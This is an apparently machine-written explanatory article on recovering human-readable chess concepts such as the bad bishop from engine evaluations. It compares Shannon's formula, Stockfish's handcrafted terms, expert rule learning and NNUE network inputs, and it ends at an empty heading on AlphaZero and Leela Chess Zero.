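# Extracting human-readable strategic features from a chess engine's evaluation

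## What an engine's number leaves out

A chess engine is a computer program that scores chess positions and selects moves. The best known, Stockfish, plays far better than any human. For a given position, it reports a number, a move, and the likely continuation. A chess teacher would instead talk about a bishop shut in by its own pawns, or a square that the opponent can never contest, and the student could apply the remark in the next game. Extracting human-readable strategic features from an engine means producing explanations like the teacher's, with the engine's own computations as the evidence. Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that an evaluation shows which move the engine prefers but leaves out the chess ideas behind the preference.

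### From a board to a score

Engines still follow the scheme that Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, laid out. It has two parts. The first is the static evaluation, a function that takes a position and returns a number without looking at any further moves. Shannon gave one as an illustration, which in compact notation reads:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

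Each Δ means White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled pawns (two on one file), backward pawns (behind their neighbours and unable to advance safely) and isolated pawns (with no friendly pawn on an adjacent file). M counts legal moves. A positive result favours White. The result is measured in pawns, though engines usually work in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

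The second part is search, the exploration of possible continuations. In Shannon's smallest example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so the static evaluation scores nine final positions. Black picks the reply that is worst for White, which leaves White's three moves with scores of +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the first, and the present position gets the score +1. Deeper searches alternate between maximum and minimum in the same way. The resulting sequence of best moves for both sides is the principal variation, which Stockfish's *General terms* defines as the line the engine rates best and therefore predicts.

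No engine can follow every branch, so Stockfish discards most of them early. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. Stockfish 18 can still search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At the end of each line, the search plays on until no winning tactical move remains, because a static score means little in the middle of an exchange. Shannon's example was a trade of queens, during which White is a queen ahead for one half-move. The number on the screen is therefore essentially the static score of a position further down the principal variation.

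Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network called NNUE rather than a formula like Shannon's. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the older evaluation computed its value from chess concepts that experts had written by hand, while the network works from basic inputs. Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation, which left no named terms to read off. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, also uses a network.

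A score of +1.00 once meant an advantage of roughly one pawn. In Stockfish, it now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means a nearly certain draw. The developers fitted this scale to games that Stockfish played against itself, and their published curves are for version 15.1, from December 2022. The chess website Lichess converts scores differently, so that +0.75 to +1.25 corresponds to a win chance of roughly 57–61%. Scores from different engines or versions cannot be compared without first checking their scales.

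### Two positions with the same pieces

In two endgames with White to move, White has a king on g2, a knight on e2 and three pawns, and Black has a king on g7, a bishop on c8 and three pawns. The only difference is that each pawn is one square further up or down its file in the second endgame than in the first. The first row of the table gives the positions in the standard shorthand, which lists the board rank by rank from Black's side, with capitals for White.

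| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | `2b5/5pk1/4p3/3pP3/3P1P2/8/4N1K1/8` | `2b5/6k1/3p1p2/3Pp3/4P3/5P2/4N1K1/8` |
| Black's pawns | d5, e6, f7 | d6, e5, f6 |
| White's pawns | d4, e5, f4 | d5, e4, f3 |
| Squares the bishop can reach | 3 (a6, b7, d7) | 7 (a6, b7, d7, e6, f5, g4, h3) |
| Of these, squares White does not guard | 3 | 3 (a6, b7, d7) |

The bishop on c8 can move only on light squares. In A, all three black pawns are also on light squares, and the one on e6 blocks the bishop's longer diagonal. In B, the pawns are on dark squares and that diagonal is open.

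Players call the bishop in A a bad bishop. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) cites the traditional definition from the chess author Watson, which says a bishop is bad when it is on the same colour as its own pawns, because they restrict it and it cannot defend the squares in front of them. Pawns on the d- and e-files matter most. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Bad Bishop* entry adds that the condition is semi-permanent, which is why programmers treat it separately from ordinary lack of mobility. In A, White's pawns on d4 and e5 block two of the three pawns that make the bishop bad.

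Black's dark squares are also weak in A. Pawns guard squares of the colour they stand on, so Black's pawns and bishop all guard light squares, and only the king can guard the dark ones. A white knight on c5 would attack the pawn on e6 and every square the bishop can move to (a6, b7 and d7), and no black pawn could chase the knight away. In B, the pawn on d6 guards c5. A player who understands this can form a plan, which they couldn't do from a score of, say, +0.40 alone. White keeps the centre closed and aims for c5, while Black tries to push the f-pawn or bring the bishop out through a6, since a bad bishop does less harm outside its pawn chain.

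The pair doesn't isolate the effect of Black's pawns, because White's pawns differ too. They stand on dark squares in A, where the bishop can never attack them, and on light squares in B, where they can be attacked. The two sides have roughly swapped formations, with the diagonal chain belonging to Black in A and to White in B. Moving only Black's pawns can't turn A into B, because Black has a pawn on e5 in B and White's pawn occupies that square in A. The count of seven squares also overstates the bishop's mobility, since White guards four of them and the bishop has three safe squares in both positions.

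Shannon's formula gives a rough sense of the sizes involved. Material cancels in both positions, and White has 13 legal moves in each. If it were Black's turn, Black would have 11 in A and 15 in B. The mobility term is therefore +0.2 in A and −0.2 in B, a difference of 40 centipawns. For comparison, Hans Berliner, a world champion of correspondence chess, estimated that a good bishop may be worth 10% more than a bad one, or about a third of a pawn. But the formula also subtracts half a pawn for each backward pawn, and reasonable definitions disagree about which of these six pawns are backward, so the total for either position could be positive or negative.

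### Four things "the information is there" can mean

Researchers use the word concept for a human-defined function that takes a position and returns a number or a yes/no answer. "Black has an isolated pawn" and "Black's bishop is bad" are both concepts. Someone who says an engine contains the information for a strategic explanation may be making any of four claims about such a concept.

**It can be computed from the board.** This is trivially true, since the position settles the answer, and we learn nothing about the engine from it. The evidence for it is a program that agrees with expert judgement, which can still be hard to write. Guid, a chess master, and the woman grandmaster Jana Krivec wrote rules for the bad bishop using the evaluation terms of Crafty, an older engine. When they later examined 200 positions themselves, the rules were right on only 59%, whereas answering "not bad" every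 time would have scored 60%. The test was somewhat unfair to the rules, because the set deliberately included many bishops that the rules had flagged as bad. A learning program that repeatedly prompted the experts to justify individual cases reached 94%, but they devised its extra features while looking at the same 200 positions, so I expect a lower figure on new ones.

**Queries to the evaluation can recover the concept.** Here we can only give the engine positions and read the scores it returns. One score is never enough, because different positions can score the same. In Shannon's formula, an extra pawn together with two extra isolated pawns gives 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, the same score as a symmetrical board. The evidence has to come from many comparisons between positions that differ in the concept and in little else, followed by correct predictions on new positions. A and B alone would prove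 very little, because "Black has a pawn on d6" separates them just as well as "Black's bishop is bad" does. Press and Golubev found that same rule in one of their test cases, where it separated the good positions from the bad ones but failed on similar boards. Guid's experts included this kind of query in their working definition, which counts a bishop as bad only if improving or exchanging it would notably change the evaluation.

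**The network's activations encode the concept.** Activations are the numbers a neural network's hidden layers compute for a position. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple model trained to predict the concept from the activations and then tested on new positions. Press and Golubev describe how McGrath and colleagues did this in 2022 for concepts such as material advantage and the bishop pair in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught engine. The first claim complicates this evidence. If the activations preserve the whole board, a sufficiently powerful probe can work out the concept even if the network doesn't. So the probe has to be simple, and it has to predict the concept more accurately than the same kind of probe applied to the raw board.

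A probe can find a concept in a network even if the engine doesn't use it to choose a move. For example, later layers could ignore a signal for bad bishops that the probe detects. To test whether the engine uses the concept, researchers can intervene by changing the encoded concept inside the network while leaving as much of the rest as possible alone. They then check whether the score changes and whether the engine chooses a different move.

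### Where search gets in the way

The static evaluation scores only the current position, but a move's merit depends on the positions that can follow. In position A, the knight can travel from e2 to c3, a4 and c5. If Black does nothing, Black's bishop has no safe square after White's third move. An engine might rank the knight move to c3 first because of that position, five half-moves away, or because of one ten full moves away, and the static score of A need not reflect either. If Black brings the bishop out to a6 in time, the threat affects the game without being carried out. Press and Golubev write more generally that a move's value depends on the continuations it allows and those it prevents, and that the idea behind it may show only several moves later. When they build their tests, they therefore have Stockfish play at least six half-moves before they look for the idea.

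Shannon wanted the static evaluation to cover effects that outlast the calculated variations, and search to handle the rest. His list of candidates for the evaluation includes the colour of the pawns' squares relative to the bishop. The deeper the search, the less the static evaluation has to cover. A program that looks three moves ahead needs some term for the bad bishop in A, but one that looks twenty moves ahead may find the moves that eventually win Black's pawn. The bishop is equally bad in both cases, but the second program's static score may not reflect it.

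Reading the end of the principal variation does not reliably recover what the number leaves out. Guid describes a careless pawn move that gives Black a strong square for a knight. Later in the line, Black exchanges that knight for a bishop and doubles White's pawns. A program that compares the first position with the last would report the lost bishop and the doubled pawns but miss the well-placed knight, which was the move's actual drawback.

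Another of Guid's examples shows that an engine can favour a good move without the concept of a bad bishop. In a classic position, a black bishop stands on c8 behind pawns on d5 and e6. With one white knight out of the way and Black to move, pushing the e-pawn frees the bishop. Crafty's evaluation terms favour the push because it leads to fewer pawns on the bishop's colour, a better square for the bishop and more squares for it to attack. But Crafty lacks the concept. Guid points out that if the two pawns stood on g6 and h7 and a black rook on d7, the bishop would clearly not be bad, yet Crafty would score it lower than in the original position.

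"Black pushed the pawn to free a bad bishop" would be a true and useful comment on that move, but it is only partly right as an account of Crafty's computation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the engine's output, beyond being true of the position. Press and Golubev score an explanation by whether its chess ideas hold up in continuations that the explaining model has not seen, and they say plainly that this does not test faithfulness. An explanation can score high on their test even if the engine reached its move by another route.

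## How handwritten evaluation functions score pawns and pieces together

A handcrafted evaluation is a static evaluation that people write as a sum of named terms, such as mobility and king safety. Shannon's formula has this form, and so did Stockfish's evaluation before a neural network replaced it. Because the static score is computed directly from these terms, listing them explains it faithfully without probes or experiments. It is harder to tell whether a term matches what players mean by its name, and for the bad bishop the match is only rough.

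### The terms and how they add up

Stockfish 12, released in 2020, still contains a full handcrafted evaluation, and Debian, a free operating system, keeps the source code online. Each term produces two numbers, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, because many features gain or lose importance as pieces leave the board. A University of Vermont page that reproduces part of the middlegame code shows the basic pattern. The program computes a term for White, computes the same term with the colours reversed, and subtracts. If $m_k$ and $e_k$ are the resulting middlegame and endgame values of term $k$, the score is roughly

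$$V = \varphi\sum_k m_k + (1-\varphi)\,s\sum_k e_k$$

The game phase φ depends on the total value of all pieces other than pawns. It runs from 1, with most pieces on the board, to 0, with few left. The TalkChess forum thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit* gives the upper and lower limits for this total as 15,258 and 3,915 of Stockfish's internal units, with φ changing linearly between them. A pawn in the endgame is worth a little over 200 units. Positions A and B, the two endgames with a white knight against a black bishop, are far below the lower limit, so only the endgame values count there. The factor s shrinks the endgame part in endings that are often drawn.

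| Term | What it measures | Example (middlegame, endgame) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A value for each piece, adjusted for its square | |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces and pawns, such as the bishop pair | |
| Pawns | Isolated, doubled, backward and connected pawns | |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | How well each piece stands | Rook on an open file: +48, +27 |
| Mobility | Useful squares that each piece attacks | Bishop with three squares: +26, +13 |
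| King safety | Pawn cover, nearby attackers, possible checks | No pawns on the king's side of the board: −17, −95 |
| Threats | Attacks on poorly defended or more valuable pieces | Knight or bishop attacks a rook: +89, +119 |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop | On the seventh rank, before adjustments: +277, +260 |
| Space | Safe central squares behind one's own pawns | Zero after many exchanges |

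Penalties for weak pawns are much smaller than Shannon's penalty of half a pawn. In a 2022 copy of Stockfish's pawn code, the basic penalty for an isolated pawn is 1 unit in the middlegame and 20 units (about a tenth of a pawn) in the endgame. The penalty for a doubled pawn is 11 in the middlegame and 51 in the endgame.

The formula is only approximately a weighted sum. For king safety, the program adds up attackers, checks and weak squares into a danger number, then squares it for the middlegame value, so a second attacker increases the penalty more than the first. The danger number also includes the difference in mobility between the two sides, so mobility enters the score twice. A late adjustment depends on the number of pawns and whether they stand on both wings. When one side is far ahead, the program skips most of the terms to save time. It also rounds the total to a multiple of 16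 units, or about 8 centipawns, which can erase the effect of a small term.

A debugging function prints the handcrafted terms as a table, with White's value, Black's value and the difference. By default, Stockfish 12 uses these terms only when one side has a large material lead, and it evaluates positions with roughly level material, such as A and B, with its neural network. The table therefore explains the static score of A or B only if the user switches the network off.

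### Where pawns enter a piece's score

Pawns affect every mobility count. A piece's count excludes any square that an enemy pawn attacks. It also excludes any square holding one of the side's own pawns if that pawn is still on its second or third rank or is blocked, with a piece or pawn of either color directly in front of it.

A rook gains 19 units in the middlegame and 7 in the endgame if its own side has no pawn on its file. If the opponent has none there either, the bonuses are 48 and 27. Exchanging a pair of pawns can therefore raise a rook's score by about a third of a middlegame pawn without the rook moving.

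Knights and bishops get a bonus on an outpost, which the code defines as a square on the fourth to sixth rank that has pawn support and that no enemy pawn can attack. In A, c5 qualifies because White's pawn on d4 protects it. A white knight on c5 would receive 34 units in the endgame, and a knight one move away, such as on a4, would receive 22. The knight is actually on e2, three moves from c5, so the static evaluation gives White no bonus for aiming there.

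The outpost term also does not account for the opponent's pieces. In B, f5 qualifies as an outpost too, since the pawn on e4 protects it and no black pawn can attack it. A knight on f5 would earn the same 34 units as one on c5 in A, but a player would value the two squares very differently. f5 is a light square on the bishop's open diagonal, so Black could exchange the bishop for the knight, whereas the bishop in A can never attack c5.

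The term closest to the idea of a bad bishop is a penalty that multiplies two counts:

$$\text{penalty} = (3,\ 7)\times n \times (u + c)$$

In the pair (3, 7), 3 is the middlegame unit and 7 is the endgame unit. Here n is the number of the side's own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, and c is the number of its blocked pawns, on either square colour, on the four central files (c to f). The value of u is 0 if one of the side's own pawns protects the bishop and 1 otherwise. According to a comment in the code, this makes the penalty smaller for a bishop outside its pawn chain.

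The evaluation multiplies the counts, so the penalty each pawn adds depends on the other pawns. Black has three pawns on light squares in A, and White's pawns block two of them, so the endgame penalty on Black's bishop is 7 × 3 × (1 + 2) = 63 units. Without White's pawn on e5, Black's e-pawn would no longer be blocked and the penalty would fall by 21 units to 42.

### The bishop in positions A and B

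The next table shows how to calculate the endgame values of mobility and the pawn penalty for Black's bishop. The last two columns each show position A with one change.

| | A | B | A with Black's pawns on f7, g6 and h7 | A with the bishop on a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares that count for mobility | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Mobility value | +13 | +24 | +57 | +54 |
| Own pawns on light squares (n) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
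| Blocked central pawns (c) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pawn penalty | −63 | 0 | −21 | −63 |
| Sum | −50 | +24 | +36 | −9 |

The bishop scores 74 units lower in A than in B. With three pawns on each side, the scaling factor s is 57/64, which reduces the gap to 66 units, or about a third of a pawn. That is close to Berliner's estimate of the difference between a good and a bad bishop. Most of the gap comes from the pawn penalty. Mobility contributes little, because White's pawns guard three of the seven squares the bishop can reach in B, so only four count. Those four include h3, even though White's king could capture the bishop there, because only pawn attacks exclude a square.

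White's knight is also slightly better off in A. It has five squares that count in A and four in B, where Black's pawn on e5 guards both d4 and f4. The extra square is worth another 6 units to White.

In the third column, Black's pawns still stand on light squares, so the bishop pays a penalty of 21 units. But its diagonal is open and no central pawn is blocked, so few players would call it bad. A commentary program that reported a bad bishop whenever the penalty was above zero would be wrong here. The sum is a better guide than the penalty alone, and it gives this bishop the highest score of the four.

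In the last column, the bishop has escaped through a6, which is what Black wants in A. The penalty still stays at 63 units because no black pawn protects the bishop on its new square. The mobility term accounts for the whole improvement. A player's single idea of a bad bishop therefore corresponds to at least two terms in Stockfish, and neither reliably identifies a bad bishop.

### Piece values and the number of pawns

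Piece values also depend on how many pawns remain, wherever they stand. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman measured this in *The Evaluation of Material Imbalances in Chess* (1999). He selected nearly 300,000 games between players of at least master strength from a database of about 925,000. For each imbalance, such as a bishop against a knight, he used the games in which it lasted at least three full moves. He compared the players' results with their ratings so that stronger players' preferences for one side would not distort the averages. He converted the results into fractions of a pawn by comparing imbalances that differed by one pawn.

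Kaufman found that a knight and a single bishop have the same average value, to within a fiftieth of a pawn. Having both bishops is worth an extra half a pawn. The knight has a very slight edge over a single bishop when each side has six or more pawns. The two are about even with five, and the bishop leads by about an eighth of a pawn with four or fewer. Kaufman reasons that the knight's ability to jump over other pieces matters less as the board empties, while rooks need open files.

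He condensed the results into a rule that starts by valuing a knight or bishop at 3¼ pawns and a rook at 5. Each pawn above five that a side has raises the value of each of its knights by 1/16 of a pawn and lowers that of each of its rooks by 1/8, and each pawn below five does the reverse. With three pawns a side, as in A and B, White's knight is worth 3⅛ pawns and Black's bishop 3¼.

The rule gives the same answer for both positions because it counts pawns without regard to where they stand. Kaufman says that positional factors, including whether the bishop is good or bad, decide between the two pieces. He also teaches that the bishop pair fully compensates for a missing pawn when the opponent's only bishop is bad. Since the bishop pair alone is worth half a pawn, this implies that a bad bishop is worth about half a pawn less than a normal one. That figure comes from his experience, while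 the pawn-count figures come from the database. The database also has a weakness, because players choose which pieces to exchange. A player who keeps a knight on a crowded board may have done so because that position suited it.

Stockfish has a similar mechanism in its imbalance term. For each side, the program computes a polynomial in the piece counts:

$$I \propto \sum_i \sum_{j\le i} n_i\,(a_{ij}\,n_j + b_{ij}\,n'_j)$$

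Here $n_i$ is the number of the side's own pieces of type i, and $n'_j$ is the number of the opponent's pieces of type j. The bishop pair counts as a type of its own. The coefficients $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ give the value of each combination. In a 2022 copy of Stockfish's *material.cpp*, the coefficients for a piece combined with a pawn of its own side are:

| Piece | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
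| Knight | 249 | 187 |
| Bishop | 118 | 137 |
| Rook | −5 | 3 |

Each extra friendly pawn therefore helps a knight most and a rook hardly at all, the order Kaufman's statistics suggest. The opponent's pawns have separate coefficients, so these figures do not give the full effect of a pawn. Kaufman's paper influenced the engine directly. A TalkChess thread, *Stockfish - material balance/imbalance evaluation*, quotes code from version 1.7.1 where a comment credits him for a penalty on redundant rooks and queens. The polynomial comes next in the code, attributed to Tord Romstad, a Stockfish developer. Like Kaufman's rule, the polynomial cannot distinguish A from B.

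### Building a rule for the bad bishop

The most careful attempt to turn an engine's terms into this concept is the study by Guid, Mozina and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Positional Features for Annotating Chess Games*. They wanted a program that could comment on games, and they started from the terms of Crafty. Guid's updated account lists three terms that bear on bad bishops, each with a defect:

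- The number of the bishop's own pawns on its colour, in which a pawn at the edge of the board counts as much as one in the centre.
- A fixed value for the bishop's square, whatever the rest of the position looks like.
- The number of squares that the bishop attacks, which may differ from its real freedom to move.

Crafty also combined the values for both of a side's bishops, so its terms couldn't show which one was bad. The Chess Programming Wiki, however, describes Crafty as scoring a bishop as bad only when its forward mobility suffers, so the first defect may not apply to every version.

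The experts' first rules called a bishop bad if there were more than a certain number of pawns on squares of its colour and it attacked fewer than a certain number of squares. The experts chose separate limits for three ranges of pawn counts. These rules were right on only 59% of the 200 test positions, all middlegames in which Black had a single bishop.

Standard learning methods did better with the same three terms. Logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum and converts it to a probability, reached 80%, so the way the experts had combined the terms was probably part of the problem. The group also measured precision, the share of bishops labelled bad that were bad, because they considered a false comment worse than silence. The best precision with Crafty's terms was 76%, so about one comment in four would have been false.

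To improve on this, the researchers used argument-based machine learning. *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, by Možina, Guid and colleagues, presents the method as a way to combine an expert with a learning program. The program learns a set of rules and picks out a position that they get wrong. The expert explains that position in ordinary chess language. If the available terms can't express the explanation, the expert defines a new term, and the program learns again.

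In the first such case, the experts said that Black's central pawns were restricting the bishop, so they wrote a table of weights for pawns on the bishop's colour, with 24 for a pawn on d5, 16 for one on e6 and 2 for one on a6. Later, an expert explained that a bishop was bad because the pawn structure left it a single square. The program then showed a position in which the pawns also restricted the bishop, but which the experts had labelled not bad. The expert compared the two positions, noticed that the second bishop had no pawns on its colour in front of it, and added the condition that a bad bishop must have such pawns in front of it.

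After 14 rounds, the experts had defined six new terms:

- the weighted total of pawns on the bishop's colour
- the same total for pawns in front of the bishop
- the same total for pawns that block its forward diagonals
- the same total for blocked pawns
- the same total for blocked pawns that also block its diagonals
- the number of squares open to the bishop if only pawns are considered

The next table gives accuracy and precision before and after. The researchers tested each method on positions held out from its training.

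| Method | Crafty's terms: accuracy / precision | With the six new terms: accuracy / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 71% / 64% | 85% / 85% |
| Logistic regression | 80% / 76% | 89% / 91% |
| Rule learning | 73% / 75% | 91% / 94% |
| Rule learning with expert arguments | not applicable | 94% / 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the new terms, which improved ordinary rule learning by 18 percentage points. Adding the experts' arguments gained 3 more, or about six positions out of 200. The arguments still mattered indirectly, because the experts had found it too hard to define the concept without seeing specific cases. The final rules can also explain a label, for example by showing that the bishop's own pawns are ahead of it and that both sides' pawns restrict it.

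In position A, the term for pawns in front of the bishop is at least 40, from the pawns on d5 and e6 alone. In position B, it is zero. Every final rule that uses this term sets its limit at 28 or lower, so the term separates the two positions as a player would, although the experts built it for middlegames and warned that endgames follow different rules. The term is also static, so a bishop that can escape next move may still count as bad. Guid relies on search to determine whether the problem will last.

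Unlike Crafty's terms, Stockfish 12's penalty grows when central pawns are blocked. But it doesn't depend on whether the pawns stand in front of the bishop or obstruct its diagonals, and it doesn't weight pawns as the experts did. In a 2022 copy of Stockfish's *evaluate.cpp*, the penalty depends on each pawn's file, but a pawn on the a- or h-file still adds 3 and 8 units, slightly more than the uniform 3 and 7 in Stockfish 12. In the experts' table, a pawn on a6 has an eighth of the weight of one on e6.

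The Stockfish project says it tuned its handwritten terms on Fishtest, its system for playing large numbers of test games. A weight may help win games because it compensates for an error in another term or for something that search tends to miss, so it need not reflect how weak a player would consider a particular pawn.

### After the terms left the engine

Stockfish's developers removed its handcrafted evaluation in 2023. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up on 13 July that refers to the removal. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* says that the old evaluation made up roughly 25% of the code and was "probably the best of its class". By then, the engine used it only where a material lead had nearly decided the game and speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers had kept it in the hope that it would supply new inputs for the network or the search,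 but it did not. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the engine lost about 2 Elo points without it, a negligible difference.

Researchers in 2026 still use the terms from handwritten evaluation functions to describe engines that no longer contain them. Some look for the terms in a network's activations, and others use them as inputs to simple formulas that imitate the network's scores. Both methods inherit the mismatches between the terms and chess players' concepts. For example, a network could match Stockfish's bishop penalty perfectly, and the bishops it penalizes could still differ from the ones a chess player would call bad.

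## How neural evaluation functions represent pawns and pieces

A neural network computes a score from the board in a series of layers, by multiplying and adding numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match some target. The intermediate results of the layers are called activations. The network has no term for mobility or bad bishops, so if it assigns Black's bishop a lower value in position A, where Black's pawns stand on light squares, than in position B, where they stand on dark ones, some combination of weights has to produce that difference. The network's design limits where the difference can arise. These limits are tight in Stockfish's NNUE and much looser in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design.

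### From the board to a score in NNUE

Each input of the original network stands for a yes/no statement such as "my king is on g2 and there is an enemy bishop on c8". *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, counts 41,024 of these inputs, covering every combination of the king's square with another piece and its square. The network evaluates the whole set twice, once for each king, with the board turned so that the king's own pawns move up it.

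Stockfish's current piece-square inputs come from two changes that the developer Sobczyk made in 2021. The first added inputs for the kings themselves (Sobczyk, 2021, *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606*). The second halved the number of inputs by mirroring the board whenever necessary to put the king on files e to h (Sobczyk, 2021, *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*). Each side now has 22,528 inputs, one for each combination of 32 king squares, 11 piece types (the two kings share one) and 64 squares.

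Position A has ten pieces, so each side has ten of these inputs on. One of White's inputs means "king on g2, enemy bishop on c8". Black's input for the same bishop, with the board turned, means "king on g2, own bishop on c1". Both inputs are also on in position B because the kings and the bishop are on the same squares.

The score then takes four steps. The sizes here come from a 2025 copy of Stockfish's source code, from just before version 18.

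1. Each input has a column of 3,072 weights. The network adds up the columns of the inputs that are on, which gives 3,072 sums for each side.
2. It clips every sum to a fixed range, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each sum in the first half of the list by its partner in the second half, leaving 1,536 products for each side.
3. A small network reduces all the products to 16 numbers. One goes straight to the output. The other 15, together with their squares, feed a layer of 32 numbers, which the network combines into one.
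4. Each input also has a weight on a direct path that skips the first three steps. The network adds these weights for each side and takes half the difference.

In compact notation:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{mover}} - P_{\text{opponent}}) + N_g(h)$$

P is a side's sum of direct weights, h is the list of products, and $N_g$ is one of eight small networks. The engine picks the network by the number of pieces on the board: the first handles up to 4 pieces, the second 5 to 8, the third 9 to 12, and so on. The direct weights also come in eight versions. A and B both fall into the third group. NNUE therefore switches weights in steps, whereas the handcrafted evaluation uses a gradual blend.

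Sobczyk added the direct path so that the network could learn piece values more easily. Without it, scores were too close to zero when one side was far ahead in material. Clipping may have contributed, since a clipped sum stops growing once it reaches its limit.

The first layer only adds up columns of weights, so the engine can usually update the sums after a move instead of recomputing them. This allows the layer to be large. When White's knight goes from e2 to c3, the engine subtracts the knight's old column from each side's sums and adds the new one. A capture requires one more subtraction. Only a king move changes all of that side's piece-square inputs, and the engine then has to add up that side's columns again. The later layers have no such shortcut, so they must be small. In the original network, the first layer had 10.5 million weights and all the others together had about 17,500.

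### Why a sum of piece values cannot make a bishop bad

The direct path shows what addition alone can express. An interaction effect is the amount by which the value of one feature depends on another. For the bishop on c8 and the pawn on e6, we can calculate it from four versions of the position:

$$I = V(\text{both}) - V(\text{bishop only}) - V(\text{pawn only}) + V(\text{neither})$$

Suppose V is a sum in which the bishop contributes $w_b$, the pawn $w_p$ and everything else r. Then

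$$I = (w_b + w_p + r) - (w_b + r) - (w_p + r) + r = 0$$

The result is zero whatever the weights are, so training cannot make such a sum lower the bishop's value because of the pawn. With piece-square inputs alone, the direct path gives Black's bishop the same value in A and B.

It can still give the two positions different totals, because the pawns stand on different squares. For example, it might value a black pawn on e6 less than one on e5. In a few positions with light-squared bishops, this difference could look like a penalty for bad bishops. But Black would lose the same amount with a knight on c8 instead of a bishop, even though the pawns don't obstruct a knight in the same way.

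A single nonlinear step is enough to create an interaction. Let b be 1 if the bishop is on c8 and 0 otherwise, and let p do the same for the pawn on e6. The expression

$$u = \max(0,\ b + p - 1)$$

equals 1 only when both pieces are there. If u then enters Black's score with a weight of −0.3, the pawn on e6 makes the bishop worth 0.3 less, and I equals −0.3. The multiplication in the second step of NNUE can do the same job. If one sum responds to the bishop and its partner to the pawn, their product is bp, which is also 1 only when both are present. Real sums contain weights for every piece on the board, so a trained network is unlikely to have a product that stands for just these two.

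There are two exceptions, both involving information that selects the weights. The first is the king's position. Each weight corresponds to a piece on one square and a king on another, so the direct path can value a bishop on c8 differently depending on whether Black's king is on g7 or e7. The input already encodes this interaction, so the network only looks up a number.

The second exception occurs when removing pieces changes which group's weights the engine uses. Removing the bishop from A leaves nine pieces, which is still in the third group. Removing the e-pawn as well leaves eight, and the engine switches to the second group's weights. The direct path can then produce a nonzero I, but all of it comes from revaluing the remaining eight pieces. Anyone who measures interactions by removing pieces has to check whether the removals cross one of these boundaries.

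### The pair inputs in Stockfish 18 and 19

Until late 2025, the relation between a bishop and its pawns could affect the score only through the clipping, the products and the small networks. Stockfish 18 changed this by adding inputs for pairs of pieces.

| Version or date | Inputs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network (2020) | A king's square with each non-king piece and its square | One small network |
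| May 2021 | Kings also count as pieces | Direct path, eight small networks |
| August 2021 | Half as many, through mirroring | Wider first layer |
| Stockfish 18 | Adds pairs in which one piece attacks or protects another | |
| February 2026 | Drops pairs whose target is a king | |
| April 2026 | Adds pawns that face another pawn directly | |
| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | Drops redundant pairs, adds "pawn-pair" inputs | Only one main network remains |

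The contributor sscg13 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, gives a deliberately simplified definition of the new inputs, in which a pair of pieces is active when the first attacks the square the second stands on. The Stockfish project calls them threat inputs, but they also cover protection, and Sylwy (2025), in the forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming*, describes them as containing both threats and defences. By sscg13's definition, the bishop on c8 and the pawn on e6 form an active pair in position A, because the bishop's diagonal runs into the pawn. In position B, both of the bishop's diagonals reach the edge of the board without meeting a piece, so the bishop attacks no piece and no such pair is active.

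The first layer therefore receives an input that distinguishes the bishop in A from the bishop in B. Stockfish's training code gives every input a weight on the direct path, so a single weight could encode a penalty for this pair. The proof that sums cannot express interactions still holds for interactions between inputs, but some inputs now represent a combination of two pieces.

A weight for this pair would still not be a bad-bishop term, because it would also have to cover the bishop's protection of the pawn on e6, which is useful if White attacks that pawn. Part of Stockfish 12's bishop penalty comes from White's pawn on e5 blocking the pawn on e6. That part depends on three pieces, the bishop and both pawns, so a sum over pairs cannot express it and the later layers have to compute it.

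The contributor anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, later extended the input pairs to include blocked pawns, where one pawn stands directly in front of another. A and B each contain two such pairs, on the d- and e-files. The old bishop penalty also used blocked pawns, but their value is now learned in training.

More inputs did not always make the engine stronger. In *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, sscg13 (2026) removed the input pairs whose target is a king. The engine still passed its tests for lost strength, and the network file shrank by 13 megabytes.

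Stockfish announced that version 19 removes redundant threat inputs and adds pawn-pair inputs. The announcement doesn't define the pawn pairs, so they may replace the face-offs from April or add to them. It mentions no change to the piece-square inputs, and three months earlier zungur (2026) still referred to both sets in *Dev Builds » 20260614-0758*. If the new inputs describe how two pawns stand relative to each other, the direct path can value parts of a pawn structure, but the network still needs the later layers to relate that structure to a bishop.

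Version 19 also removed a second, smaller network that had evaluated lopsided positions since Stockfish 16.1. In the 2025 code, the smaller network had 128 sums for each side, while the main one had 3,072. In those versions, the scores before and after taking a rook off the board could come from different networks. This can't happen in version 19, although the eight piece-count groups can still cause jumps in the score.

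### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

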